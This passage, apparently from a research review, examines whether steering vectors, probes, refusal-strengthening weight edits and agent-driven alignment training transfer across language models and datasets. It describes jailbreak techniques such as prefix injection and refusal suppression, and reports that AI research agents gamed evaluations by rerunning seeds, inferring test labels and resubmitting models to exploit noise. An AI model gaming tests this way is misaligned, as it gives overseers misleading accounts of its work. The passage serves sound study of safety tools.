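Da Silva and colleagues also compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabularies, attention types and other design features, and found none that explained the differences. They note that the models also differ in training data and procedure, which the researchers couldn't vary separately. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found that steering success also depends strongly on the concept and the examples used to build the vector.

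### Detecting a concept and changing it

Many steering methods for safety use one direction for a concept such as truthfulness. One option is to train a probe to detect the concept and push the activations along the probe's direction. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one for steering, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

To see why the two can differ, suppose a model stores truthfulness in two activations that are both 2 higher, on average, for true statements than for false ones. Within each group, the activations are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 for the first and 1 for the second. The best probe then gives the second activation nine times the weight of the first and has an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.81 for a probe with equal weights. But true and false statements differ equally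 in both activations, so steering along the best probe's direction mainly changes the second and leaves most of the difference in the first.

The direction from one group's average to the other's is called the mean difference, and many steering methods use it. Sadeghi and Becker tested it along with a series of directions between it and the best probe:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how the activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to activations that vary a lot within a group. As λ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference.

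Stronger steering increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so the directions were compared at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

In all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was, for both truthfulness and sentiment. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, steering along a direction near the best probe's had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe's direction steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two did 27% to 56% better. But when the texts used for probing and steering were matched, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

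In Gemma, the mean-difference direction for truthfulness steered the model even though it was little better than guessing as a probe (AUROC 0.60). A researcher who chose steering directions by probe accuracy would have rejected it.

The choice of layer matters more for steering than for probing. In Gemma, the best probe for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.968 at layer 21 and 0.964 at layer 27, while the effect of steering along the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.05. (The effect is the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of the true answer and the best false one.)

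The best layer for steering truthfulness also differed between models, at 31% of the way through Llama and 44% of the way through Qwen and Gemma. At Llama's best relative depth, steering had less than half its best effect in both Qwen and Gemma. The allowed side effect varied somewhat from layer to layer, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, it suggests that refitting a steering method to a new model at the same relative depth can make the method look much weaker than it is.

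Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models toward saying that they don't know. On questions where a model gave varying wrong answers, this raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Where the model kept repeating the same wrong answer, the share rose by only 2 to 5 points. The method worked in all three families, but it had little effect on confident errors in any of them.

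### Moving a steering direction to another model

All of these tests used a new direction for each model. Sadeghi and Becker also moved the mean difference from one model to another with linear maps fitted on neutral text, using the separate rules for probes and steering vectors. They then compared the effect of the moved difference with that of the target model's own mean difference.

The transferred directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept, they kept a smaller share than transferred probes, which kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC. But most of the cases were inconclusive by the standard Sadeghi and Becker set before the experiment, which weakens the evidence that steering transfers worse than probing. They counted 80% or more as strong transfer and less than 50% as weak, and steering fell between the two in nine of the 12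 cases. Two cases showed strong transfer of both methods, and only one showed strong transfer of probing and weak transfer of steering.

The 12 cases aren't independent either, since they come from three models and two concepts. When the measure was the distance between the two groups instead of AUROC, probes did better in only nine cases. The maps may also account for some of the steering loss, because they fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text. The results support a tendency in these three models, but not a general law.

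Starting with a better direction didn't reduce the share of the effect lost in transfer. For sentiment, a direction between the best probe and the mean difference had a stronger effect after transfer than the mean difference did in all six model pairs. But the target models' own version of that direction was also stronger than their own mean difference. The transferred direction kept 62% to 85% of the effect of the target's own version, about the same as the mean difference, which kept 65% to 93%.

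Using the wrong rule can remove almost all of the effect. When Sadeghi and Becker used the rule for probes to move Gemma's mean differences to the other models, the vectors kept at most 7% of their effect, and for truthfulness they pushed slightly in the wrong direction. Researchers who report that a steering vector failed to transfer should therefore say how they moved it.

### A safety vector exchanged between two Qwen models

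Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, provide a more encouraging result with a method that strengthens refusals permanently. They take a model's average activations on 50 harmful requests and subtract its average on 50 harmless ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is the safety vector s. They then change every weight matrix W that writes to the model's main stream of activations:

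W′ = W + α s mᵀ

where m is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. For an input z, the new matrix produces Wz + α(m·z)s, so it adds a push along s. The size of the push is proportional to m·z, the average of the numbers in Wz, and it reverses direction if that average is negative. How strongly the method acts therefore depends on each model's weights and inputs as well as on α.

The method transferred well after Abu Shairah and colleagues retuned it for each model, with a new vector and the layer that worked best on separate validation prompts. They tried it on nine chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi lines, and the refusal rate for harmful requests rose in all nine, by 0.2 to 18.2 percentage points. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate fell from 90.7% to 36.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 42.3% to 8.2% on Gemma-2B.

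The models still answered at least 91% of ordinary harmless instructions, but that test is fairly easy because a model that has become too cautious usually first refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Abu Shairah and colleagues could swap the safety vectors of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, two of the models they studied, without a map because the two models' activation vectors have the same length. The table shows attack success rates on three sets of jailbreak prompts.

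| Model | Safety vector | DAN | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 32.3% | 7.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | its own | 5.0% | 1.6% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | from the 32B model | 5.0% | 0.9% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 42.0% | 18.4% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | its own | 21.7% | 12.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | from the 14B model | 28.7% | 12.5% | 76.9% |

The 14B model did better with the 32B model's vector than with its own. The 32B model did worse with the 14B model's vector, but still got 60% to 95% of the benefit it got from its own. In both models, the 32B model's vector was at least as good as the 14B model's on every test. The quality of the vector seems to have mattered more than whether it came from the same model.

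This result is surprising because ordinary probes performed at chance when moved directly between Llama and Mistral. The two models in the exchange have activation vectors with 5,120 dimensions, and unrelated directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.01. If the exchange worked because both models represent refusal in a similar direction, they must share some of their internal coordinates, perhaps because of how Alibaba trained them. Abu Shairah and colleagues do not establish the cause.

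They also didn't report the same test with a random vector, which matters because a push in any direction can change a model's answers. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, a random push raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 1 to 9 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied. A random vector probably wouldn't have reduced attacks on the 14B model as much as the 32B model's vector did, but it might account for some of the smaller gains in the 32B model. Since both models belong to the same family, the exchange provides little evidence about transfer to a different family.

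### Side effects on jailbreak resistance

Even if steering has the intended effect on a new model, its side effects may differ. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, studied how steering for other purposes changes a model's resistance to jailbreaks. For each of six models, they built mean-difference vectors for nine behaviors, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, and chose a layer where steering worked well.

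They then tested 100 harmful requests in three forms: the plain request, the request with an instruction to begin the answer with a sentence agreeing to help (prefix injection), and the request with an instruction not to apologize or use typical words of refusal (refusal suppression). The table shows how much steering changed the attack success rate, in percentage points, averaged over all behaviors and strengths.

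| Model | Plain request | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

A developer who tested a steering method for side effects only on Llama 2 would have seen attack success change by less than 5 points on average. On Qwen2.5-14B, the same method changed it by about 21 points under prefix injection. Testing only plain requests would have missed most of the problem on the three larger Qwen models, where attack success on those requests changed by 2 to 3 points on average. In the most extreme cases, steering raised attack success by 57 points or lowered it by 50.

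Steering toward sycophancy generally made models easier to jailbreak, and steering toward coordination with other AIs made them harder to jailbreak. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. A developer who steers a model away from coordinating with other AIs to make it safer might therefore make it easier to jailbreak.

Li and colleagues trace the side effects to each model's refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Steering vectors that point partly against this direction weaken refusals. Under prefix injection, the correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors, but the agreement across three model families is impressive.

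Qwen2.5-3B was the exception, with a correlation of 0.15. Steering hardly changed its results under prefix injection, so there was little variation to explain. With the other two forms of request, its correlations were −0.82 and −0.94, similar to those of the other models.

The effects varied much more in size than in direction. For the same cosine and strength setting, attack success changed about five times as much in Qwen2.5-32B as in Llama 2 7B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive. However, they didn't scale their vectors to a common length, so the same strength setting may have added a larger vector in some models.

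Removing the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction reduced the side effects by 11% to 25% on average, much less than one might expect from the high correlations. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers may restore the removed part. A developer can use the cosine with the refusal direction to identify risky vectors on a new model, but can measure how much the steered model's resistance has changed only by attacking it.

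## Do alignment methods found on small open models work on production models?

Researchers can test alignment training methods cheaply on small open models. Production models, which companies offer to the public, are usually much larger, and often only the companies that own them can retrain them. There is therefore little evidence on whether methods that work on small models also work on production models. Two 2026 studies by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship program provide some. In both, AI agents invented and tested the methods.

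### Learning from a weaker teacher

The April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The teacher was a Qwen1.5 chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The teacher's labels contained many errors, and the aim was to get the student to learn as much as possible from them anyway. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

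PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a score on test examples, and the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their code and findings, then reached 0.97 in five days.

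The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set effectively became a validation set, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Agents sometimes trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. They also worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the team disqualified entries that gamed the setup. The remaining entries were still selected by their test scores.

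Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding problems, where the student had to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's judgments before training, which were much weaker on code. These tests measured how well the methods transfer to new data but not to a new model.

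### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues tested a method in production by applying it to Claude Sonnet 4, with a different set of chat preferences and Anthropic's own training system. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

According to the full report, the method tried in production had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the Qwen models, while the best method had reached 0.97. Anthropic nevertheless describes the method it tried as the agents' most effective one. The researchers tried only one idea in production, so the best method remains untested there.

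The method they tried corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which of the two answers is better. Use several prompt wordings and both orders of the answers, and record how strongly the model prefers one.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on examples of this kind, using the teacher's confidence, the strong model's preference and whether the two agree.
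3. Combine the teacher's label with the strong model's preference by Bayes' rule. This gives a probability that each answer is the better one.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, then use its predictions to improve the estimates. Do this twice.

Suppose the teacher chooses answer A and is right on 70% of such examples, while the strong model's preference gives answer B an 80% chance of being better. The probability that A is better is then

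(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.37

and the corrected label favors B. If the strong model has no preference, the result is 0.70 and the teacher's label stands. The method therefore corrects very little when the strong model's preferences are weak. Wen and colleagues report that this was the problem in production, where the base model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels in a useful way.

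They give two explanations for the failure. One is that the trial was crude, because they asked the model to name A or B without letting it reason first. They suspect a better way of asking would have produced a stronger signal. The other is that the agents tend to exploit features of the models and data they work with, so their methods fail where those features are missing.

Both explanations may be right. The method needed clear preferences from the strong model. The Qwen model had them on the original task, and better questions might have revealed them in Sonnet 4 too.

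The result looks like development-model overfitting, but the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. The method that failed on code had a similar weakness even though the models hadn't changed. One failed trial of one idea also can't show how often such methods fail in production.

Agents that search only on small models can also make the opposite error and discard methods that would have helped a production model. Wen and colleagues note that approaches based on reinforcement learning and on examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones.

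### Ten alignment failures and ten larger models

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had more encouraging results. It covered ten kinds of undesirable behavior, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours developing training methods for one small model. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

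The agents optimized for three to five benchmarks per failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, and it was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimizing for but never saw the test examples.

A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following, but it was loose. All ten reported methods made instruction following worse, and five of the failed methods lowered it by about 10 to 12 points.

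Chen and colleagues used three further tests:

- **A hidden benchmark.** It measured the same failure in a different setting. The agents knew that there would be such a test, but not which benchmark it was. For power seeking, it consisted of text-adventure games that the search hadn't used. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.
- **Audits with Petri.** In this tool, one AI model converses with the trained model for up to five turns and tries to bring out the unwanted behavior. The selected methods made the small models safer for almost every failure and conversation length.
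- **A larger model.** The researchers applied the selected method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original.

They used results on the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to use in the audits and on the larger models. That benchmark was therefore part of the selection, unlike the audits.

How much the third test shows about overfitting depends on whether the larger models came from the same families as the small ones. An appendix to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the paper, lists the larger models. The table counts Llama 3.1 and 3.2 as one family, and Phi-4-mini and Phi-4 as another. "Gap closed" is the overall score on the small model.

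| Failure | Gap closed | Small model | Larger model | Size ratio | Same family? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 | yes |
| Deception | 82% | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 4.5 | yes |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 | yes |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi-4-mini | Phi-4 14B | 3.7 | yes |
| Hallucination | 40% | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 | yes |
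| Sycophancy | 26% | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 | yes |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Phi-4-mini | Olmo-3-7B | 1.8 | no |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo-3-7B | Phi-4 14B | 2 | no |
| Power seeking | 41% | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4 14B | 4.7 | no |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo-3-7B | Phi-4 14B | 2 | no |

Six of the ten tests stayed within a model family, and the other four used a held-out family. The largest jump in size, from Llama-3.2-3B to Phi-4 14B, was also a change of family.

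Chen and colleagues report that the gains on the hidden benchmark carried over to all ten larger models. In the audits, the trained larger models were at least as safe as the untrained ones. The methods therefore still worked after refitting on a new family, unlike circuit breakers, which protected Qwen only weakly with Llama's settings.

One likely reason is that many of these methods adapt to a new model automatically. About 74% of the methods the agents proposed built their training data from the answers of the model being trained, so running one on a new model generates new data suited to that model.

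The evidence has limits. The methods were compared with the untrained larger model, which shows that they still helped but not how much better a method developed on that model would have been. Three of the four tests that switched model family used the same larger model, Phi-4 14B. All ten larger models were open and had at most 14 billion parameters, so they still differ greatly from a production model.

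### Optimizing a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues also tested whether having to improve several benchmarks at once was what made the agents' methods generalize. They had one team develop a method against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output take over the model. Only one benchmark counted toward that team's score.

The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others from the usual set, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model slightly worse on the second. In the main study, this method would have scored zero overall.

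But the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, which tests agents that use tools. A researcher who checked only that benchmark would have concluded that the method generalized well.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a clearer result. Three teams, each with eight agents, optimized for different benchmarks on Phi-4-mini. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. But each team's winning method changed the average score on benchmarks the team hadn't optimized for by no more than 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale.

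Optimizing for a single benchmark also rewarded methods that made the model refuse more. On StrongREJECT, one of the three benchmarks, methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusals closed 95% of the gap, while acceptable methods closed 43%.

The model stayed the same throughout these experiments, so the agents had overfitted to the data. In the main study, the agents worked on only one model per failure, but their methods still helped other model families. Using a single benchmark therefore seems to have done more harm than using a single model. The two experiments measured different things, so the comparison is loose, but it supports Anthropic's advice after the April study to let agents test their ideas on several domains and datasets.

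### Searching on the production model itself

The August study also included a trial on a production-scale model. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for ways to improve an early checkpoint, or intermediate version, of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some initial training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and a Petri audit scored each one on all ten failures together. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

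The Opus trial succeeded, but it tested something different from the Sonnet 4 trial, which failed. In the Sonnet 4 trial, the agents had found the method on small Qwen models, so any benefit specific to those models could disappear. In the Opus trial, the checkpoint was also the development model. Sonnet 5 tested every solution on it and kept whatever worked best there, including anything that worked only there.

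The search procedure was carried over from the small models, but the solution was new. The 65% therefore shows that an automated search can succeed on a production-scale model, but not that a solution found on a small model would work on it.

A company that wants to improve one model may only need to search directly on that model, just as a probe trained for one model can be the best choice for monitoring it. But the search requires training the large model dozens of times, and the company may have to repeat it for the next model. Outside researchers can't run this search on a closed model.

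The comparison with 72% also overstates how well the search did, because the 65% is the best result on the same audit that guided the search. Anthropic adds that the researchers did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and that the audit is only a proxy for behavior in real use.

Chen and colleagues also ran the search directly on two open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week. The average audit score, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer, fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. Some solutions scored much better on safety, but the researchers rejected them because they made the models refuse more harmless requests. These runs, too, show that the search works on larger models, but they don't show that its solutions transfer between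 models.

### Does automated search make overfitting worse?

Agents can try many more methods than people can. In the August study, they tested roughly 150 methods per failure. A longer search on one model tends to raise the winning method's score on that model faster than its benefit on other models, as in the earlier example with 20 configurations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of so many noisy scores biases the result upward. The researchers found 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping that noise would raise its score.

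The audits suggest that the later part of the search added little. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5, the winner 2.1 and the untrained model 8.7. The agents may have overfitted to the benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues point out that the small models may also have been close to the safest behavior they could learn. The pattern is uncertain because the audits covered only four methods for each of two failures.

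Two studies outside safety found that agents can search for a long time without overfitting much to their data. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built agents for machine-learning competitions. Earlier agents had won medals in 9 to 13 percentage points more of their runs when the final entry was chosen by test score instead of validation score, which looked like severe overfitting to the validation data. The researchers hid the labels, scored all entries on the same data and kept separate data for the final choice. The agents' results then kept improving up to 72 hours, and the researchers concluded that noisy evaluation had caused most of the earlier problem.

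Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets. The agents overfitted only slightly when they could see scores but not the validation data. When the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means, that score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data in 38 of 102 cases.

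Bertran and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a long search can be safe. Suppose a search can follow M possible paths, and each leads to one final model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on n validation examples then differs from the true error rate by at most

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

for every one of those models. M appears only inside a logarithm, so even a huge number of possible paths widens the margin only moderately. In one of their settings, agents learned only whether each new model beat the previous best on 5,000 validation examples. The margin was 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement, although about 14 million different paths could have led there.

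This reassurance doesn't apply to overfitting to a development model. For that problem, the sample would have to be models rather than prompts, and a search on a single model has n = 1. The formula then gives a margin of more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing, however many test prompts the researchers use.

Neither Anthropic study measured how search length affects transfer to other models, and neither can show whether agents' methods transfer worse than people's. The April study tried only one idea in production. In the August study, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods that did worse than the agents' best, but Chen and colleagues tested those proposals only on the small models. The August results do show that a method chosen from about 150 candidates on one model can still help a model from another family.

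## How much of the loss comes from the model and how much from the data?

When a safety tool does worse on a new model, something else has often changed too, such as the prompts, labels or answer format. In the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the model, the chat preferences and the training system all changed at once. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Testing on more model families won't fix a probe that has learned the style of one dataset.

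### Four comparisons

Separating the model's effect from the data's requires four scores for the same tool: one with the original model and data, one with only the data changed, one with only the model changed, and one with both changed. Bakker and Louizos report all four for their anchored probes, which describe activations by their angles to reference examples. They trained the probes that predict whether a model's solution will be correct on MATH, a set of competition problems, and also tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The table shows AUROC on a scale from 0 to 100.

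| Test problems | Same model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| GSM8K | 75.3 | 70.5 |

Changing only the data lowered the probes' score by 6.5 points, and changing only the model lowered it by 3.8. Together these drops add up to 10.3 points, close to the 11.3-point drop (from 81.8 to 70.5) when both changed. Attributing that whole drop to the model would overstate the model's share two- to threefold.

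The split between model and data is less certain than it looks, because the scores for new models come from the source probe that did best on other labeled models. The scores for new data involved no such selection, since there was only one source dataset. Averaged over all source models, the score on MATH is 75.2. By that measure, moving to a new model lowers the score by 6.6 points, as much as moving to new data does.

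GSM8K may also be harder for any probe, including one trained on it. The models solved 91% of its problems, compared with 73% of MATH, and their few mistakes may be harder to predict. If so, part of the 6.5-point loss isn't due to transfer.

The loss from a change of data also depends on the tool. An ordinary probe's score fell from 77.9 on MATH to 63.0 on GSM8K with the model unchanged. It lost more from the new data alone than the anchored probes lost when both the data and the model changed.

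### Keeping the test set fixed

Bakker and Louizos's safety and trivia experiments allow a cleaner comparison, in which the test set stays the same and only the source of the probe's training examples changes. In each row of the next table, the first score is for a probe trained on the target model and the same dataset as the test. The other scores are for probes trained on another dataset, another model, or both.

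| Test set | Other training set | Same model and data | Other data | Other model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-chat | BeaverTails | 87.5 | 70.2 | 83.6 | 65.1 |
| BeaverTails | Toxic-chat | 94.9 | 85.5 | 86.4 | 79.6 |
| SciQ | TruthfulQA | 99.4 | 88.0 | 99.3 | 82.6 |
| MMLU | TruthfulQA | 96.2 | 81.6 | 96.2 | 80.6 |
| MMLU | SciQ | 96.2 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 96.1 |
| TruthfulQA | SciQ | 89.1 | 74.0 | 73.1 | 74.3 |

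On Toxic-chat, the data clearly mattered more. Training on the other dataset lowered the score by 17.3 points, and training on another model lowered it by 3.9, or 5.9 without selecting the source probe. On BeaverTails, the two losses were about equal, and without selection the loss from changing the model was larger (13.8 points against 9.4). Even for one pair of datasets, the relative size of the two losses depends on which dataset is the test set.

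Toxic-chat examples were relatively far from the reference examples of the BeaverTails probes. Bakker and Louizos tried mixing in unlabeled reference examples from the new dataset. In the version of the method they used for this, the gap between the two directions of transfer shrank from 9.6 points to 1.9. But with the best source probes, the average over both directions fell from 75.0 to 70.4, so better coverage alone didn't solve the problem.

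The last row of the table shows that the losses from changing the data and changing the model don't always sum. On TruthfulQA, the loss was 15.1 points with other data, 16.0 with another model, and only 14.8 with both. This makes sense if every transferred probe falls back on the same cruder signal, because once one change has removed the finer signal, the other doesn't reduce performance further.

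The crude signal may be the option that the model is about to choose, which would give a score close to the models' 69% accuracy on these questions. The weakest target, Llama-3.2-3B, also fits this explanation. It answered only 56% correctly, and probes from other models averaged 46.4 on it, although its own probe worked well. In a case like this, there is no good way to say what percentage of the loss is due to the model.

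In the safety tests, each model wrote its own responses, so changing the model also changed the data. Researchers could remove this difference in data by having both models read the same responses.

Small changes in wording can hurt probes more than a change of model does. Bakker and Louizos trained probes with their standard trivia prompt and tested them on a shorter version without the system message. On the model they were trained on, ordinary probes lost an average of 11.1 points across six trivia tests, and anchored probes lost 8.1. Anchored probes lost only 4.1 points when they were moved to another model with the standard prompt.

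The transferred probes' scores changed by only 1.1 points with the shorter prompt, so they outscored the target models' own probes. Bakker and Louizos suggest that a model's own probe may use features that are predictive only for that model and style of prompt. A transferred probe can't use those features, so changing the prompt would affect it less. They call this interpretation tentative because they tried only a few variants of one prompt.

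### Twenty-nine datasets and a few typing errors

Ordinary tests often miss the effect of new data because training and test examples come from the same sources. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones, using about 168,000 prompts from 29 public datasets. When they split the prompts at random, so that every dataset contributed to both training and testing, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.998.

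They then left out one whole dataset at a time and tested the probes on it. The AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe, and accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%. Results also varied greatly with the dataset left out. In the random split, a probe can do well partly by identifying a prompt's source from its length, format or recurring phrases, but these cues are of little use on an unfamiliar dataset.

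The probes kept 62% to 84% of their AUROC above chance. Bakker and Louizos's safety probes kept 81% to 90% when moved between models in the original pool. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it suggests that one unfamiliar dataset can reduce performance as much as an unfamiliar model.

David and colleagues also found that a few ordinary typing errors made a probe miss more malicious prompts. The errors changed an average of 3.3 characters per prompt, mostly near the end, where a linear probe reads the activations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of malicious prompts the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while its AUROC fell by less than 0.006.

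A typo changes the activations sharply at one token, but the effect mostly fades within about ten tokens. Adding a short fixed text after the user's message and reading the activations there recovered 95% of the loss. Other designs had different weaknesses. For example, a small neural network that averages over the whole prompt lost only 0.3 percentage points from typos near the end of the prompt, but 16.8 when every second word contained a typo.

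The same pattern of activation changes appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, though David and colleagues tested the probes only on Llama. A developer who moved such a probe to another model and tested it on real users' messages instead of clean text could easily mistake the loss caused by the change in text for a failure to transfer between models.

### A detector of rule violations that failed on safety data

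*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) measured the effect of larger changes in the data. The paper's detector estimates whether a text describes a violation of a written rule, such as a data protection law. It computes the direction between a model's average activations on compliant and violating texts, then scores a new text by how far its activations lie along that direction.

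The study used 11 datasets: four about compliance in fields such as finance and medicine, and seven about safety. Its main experiments all used Llama-3.2-1B.

| Training data | Test data | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | Each of the 11 datasets | 0.849 |
| The ten other datasets | Each of the 11 datasets | 0.728 |
| Compliance datasets only | Safety datasets | 0.552 |
| Safety datasets only | Compliance datasets | 0.476 |

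Sadhu and colleagues describe the last two results as a collapse "across families", but they mean families of datasets, not of models. Without that context, a reader could easily mistake the 0.552 for a failed transfer between Llama and Qwen.

Even 0.552 may overstate the remaining signal. Random directions averaged 0.557 in the test with one dataset left out, because choosing the best of many layers on labeled data makes even a useless direction look slightly informative. The 0.476 average combines very different results. The detector trained on safety data scored 0.784 on OmniCompliance, the largest collection of compliance cases, but only 0.294 on finance and 0.314 on law, where it mostly ranked the examples in reverse.

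After a smaller change in the data, a detector can rank examples almost as well as before but raise many more false alarms at the same threshold. OmniCompliance covers 20 areas of regulation, and a detector trained on one area had an average AUROC of 0.943 on the others, compared with 0.952 on its own. But when Sadhu and colleagues set the threshold to give 5% false alarms in one area, the false alarm rate rose to at least 26% in the worst one in twenty transfers to another area. Someone who moves a monitor to a new model and keeps the old threshold could therefore see more false alarms because of either the new model or a change in the data.

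### What a deception probe learns from its prompts

Training examples can matter more than the other choices in building a probe. To train many deception probes, researchers instruct a model to be honest or deceptive, then give it the beginning of a factual statement. The statement is the same in both cases, so the probe has to learn the effect of the instruction. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens that the probe reads.

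The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In a repeat of the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

Each analysis used a single model, so differences between models could not contribute to the variance, and these figures don't show that the instructions matter more than the model. The percentages also depend on how widely each factor varied, and the researchers compared only three layers on Gemma. The close agreement between the two models doesn't show that the same instructions worked best on both.

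Results on different test sets are more direct evidence of a data problem. On Gemma, a probe trained with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten deception datasets. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a lie, but only 0.374 on a test of whether the model contradicts facts it knows when pressured to lie. Training with instructions about lying under pressure raised the score on that test to 0.697.

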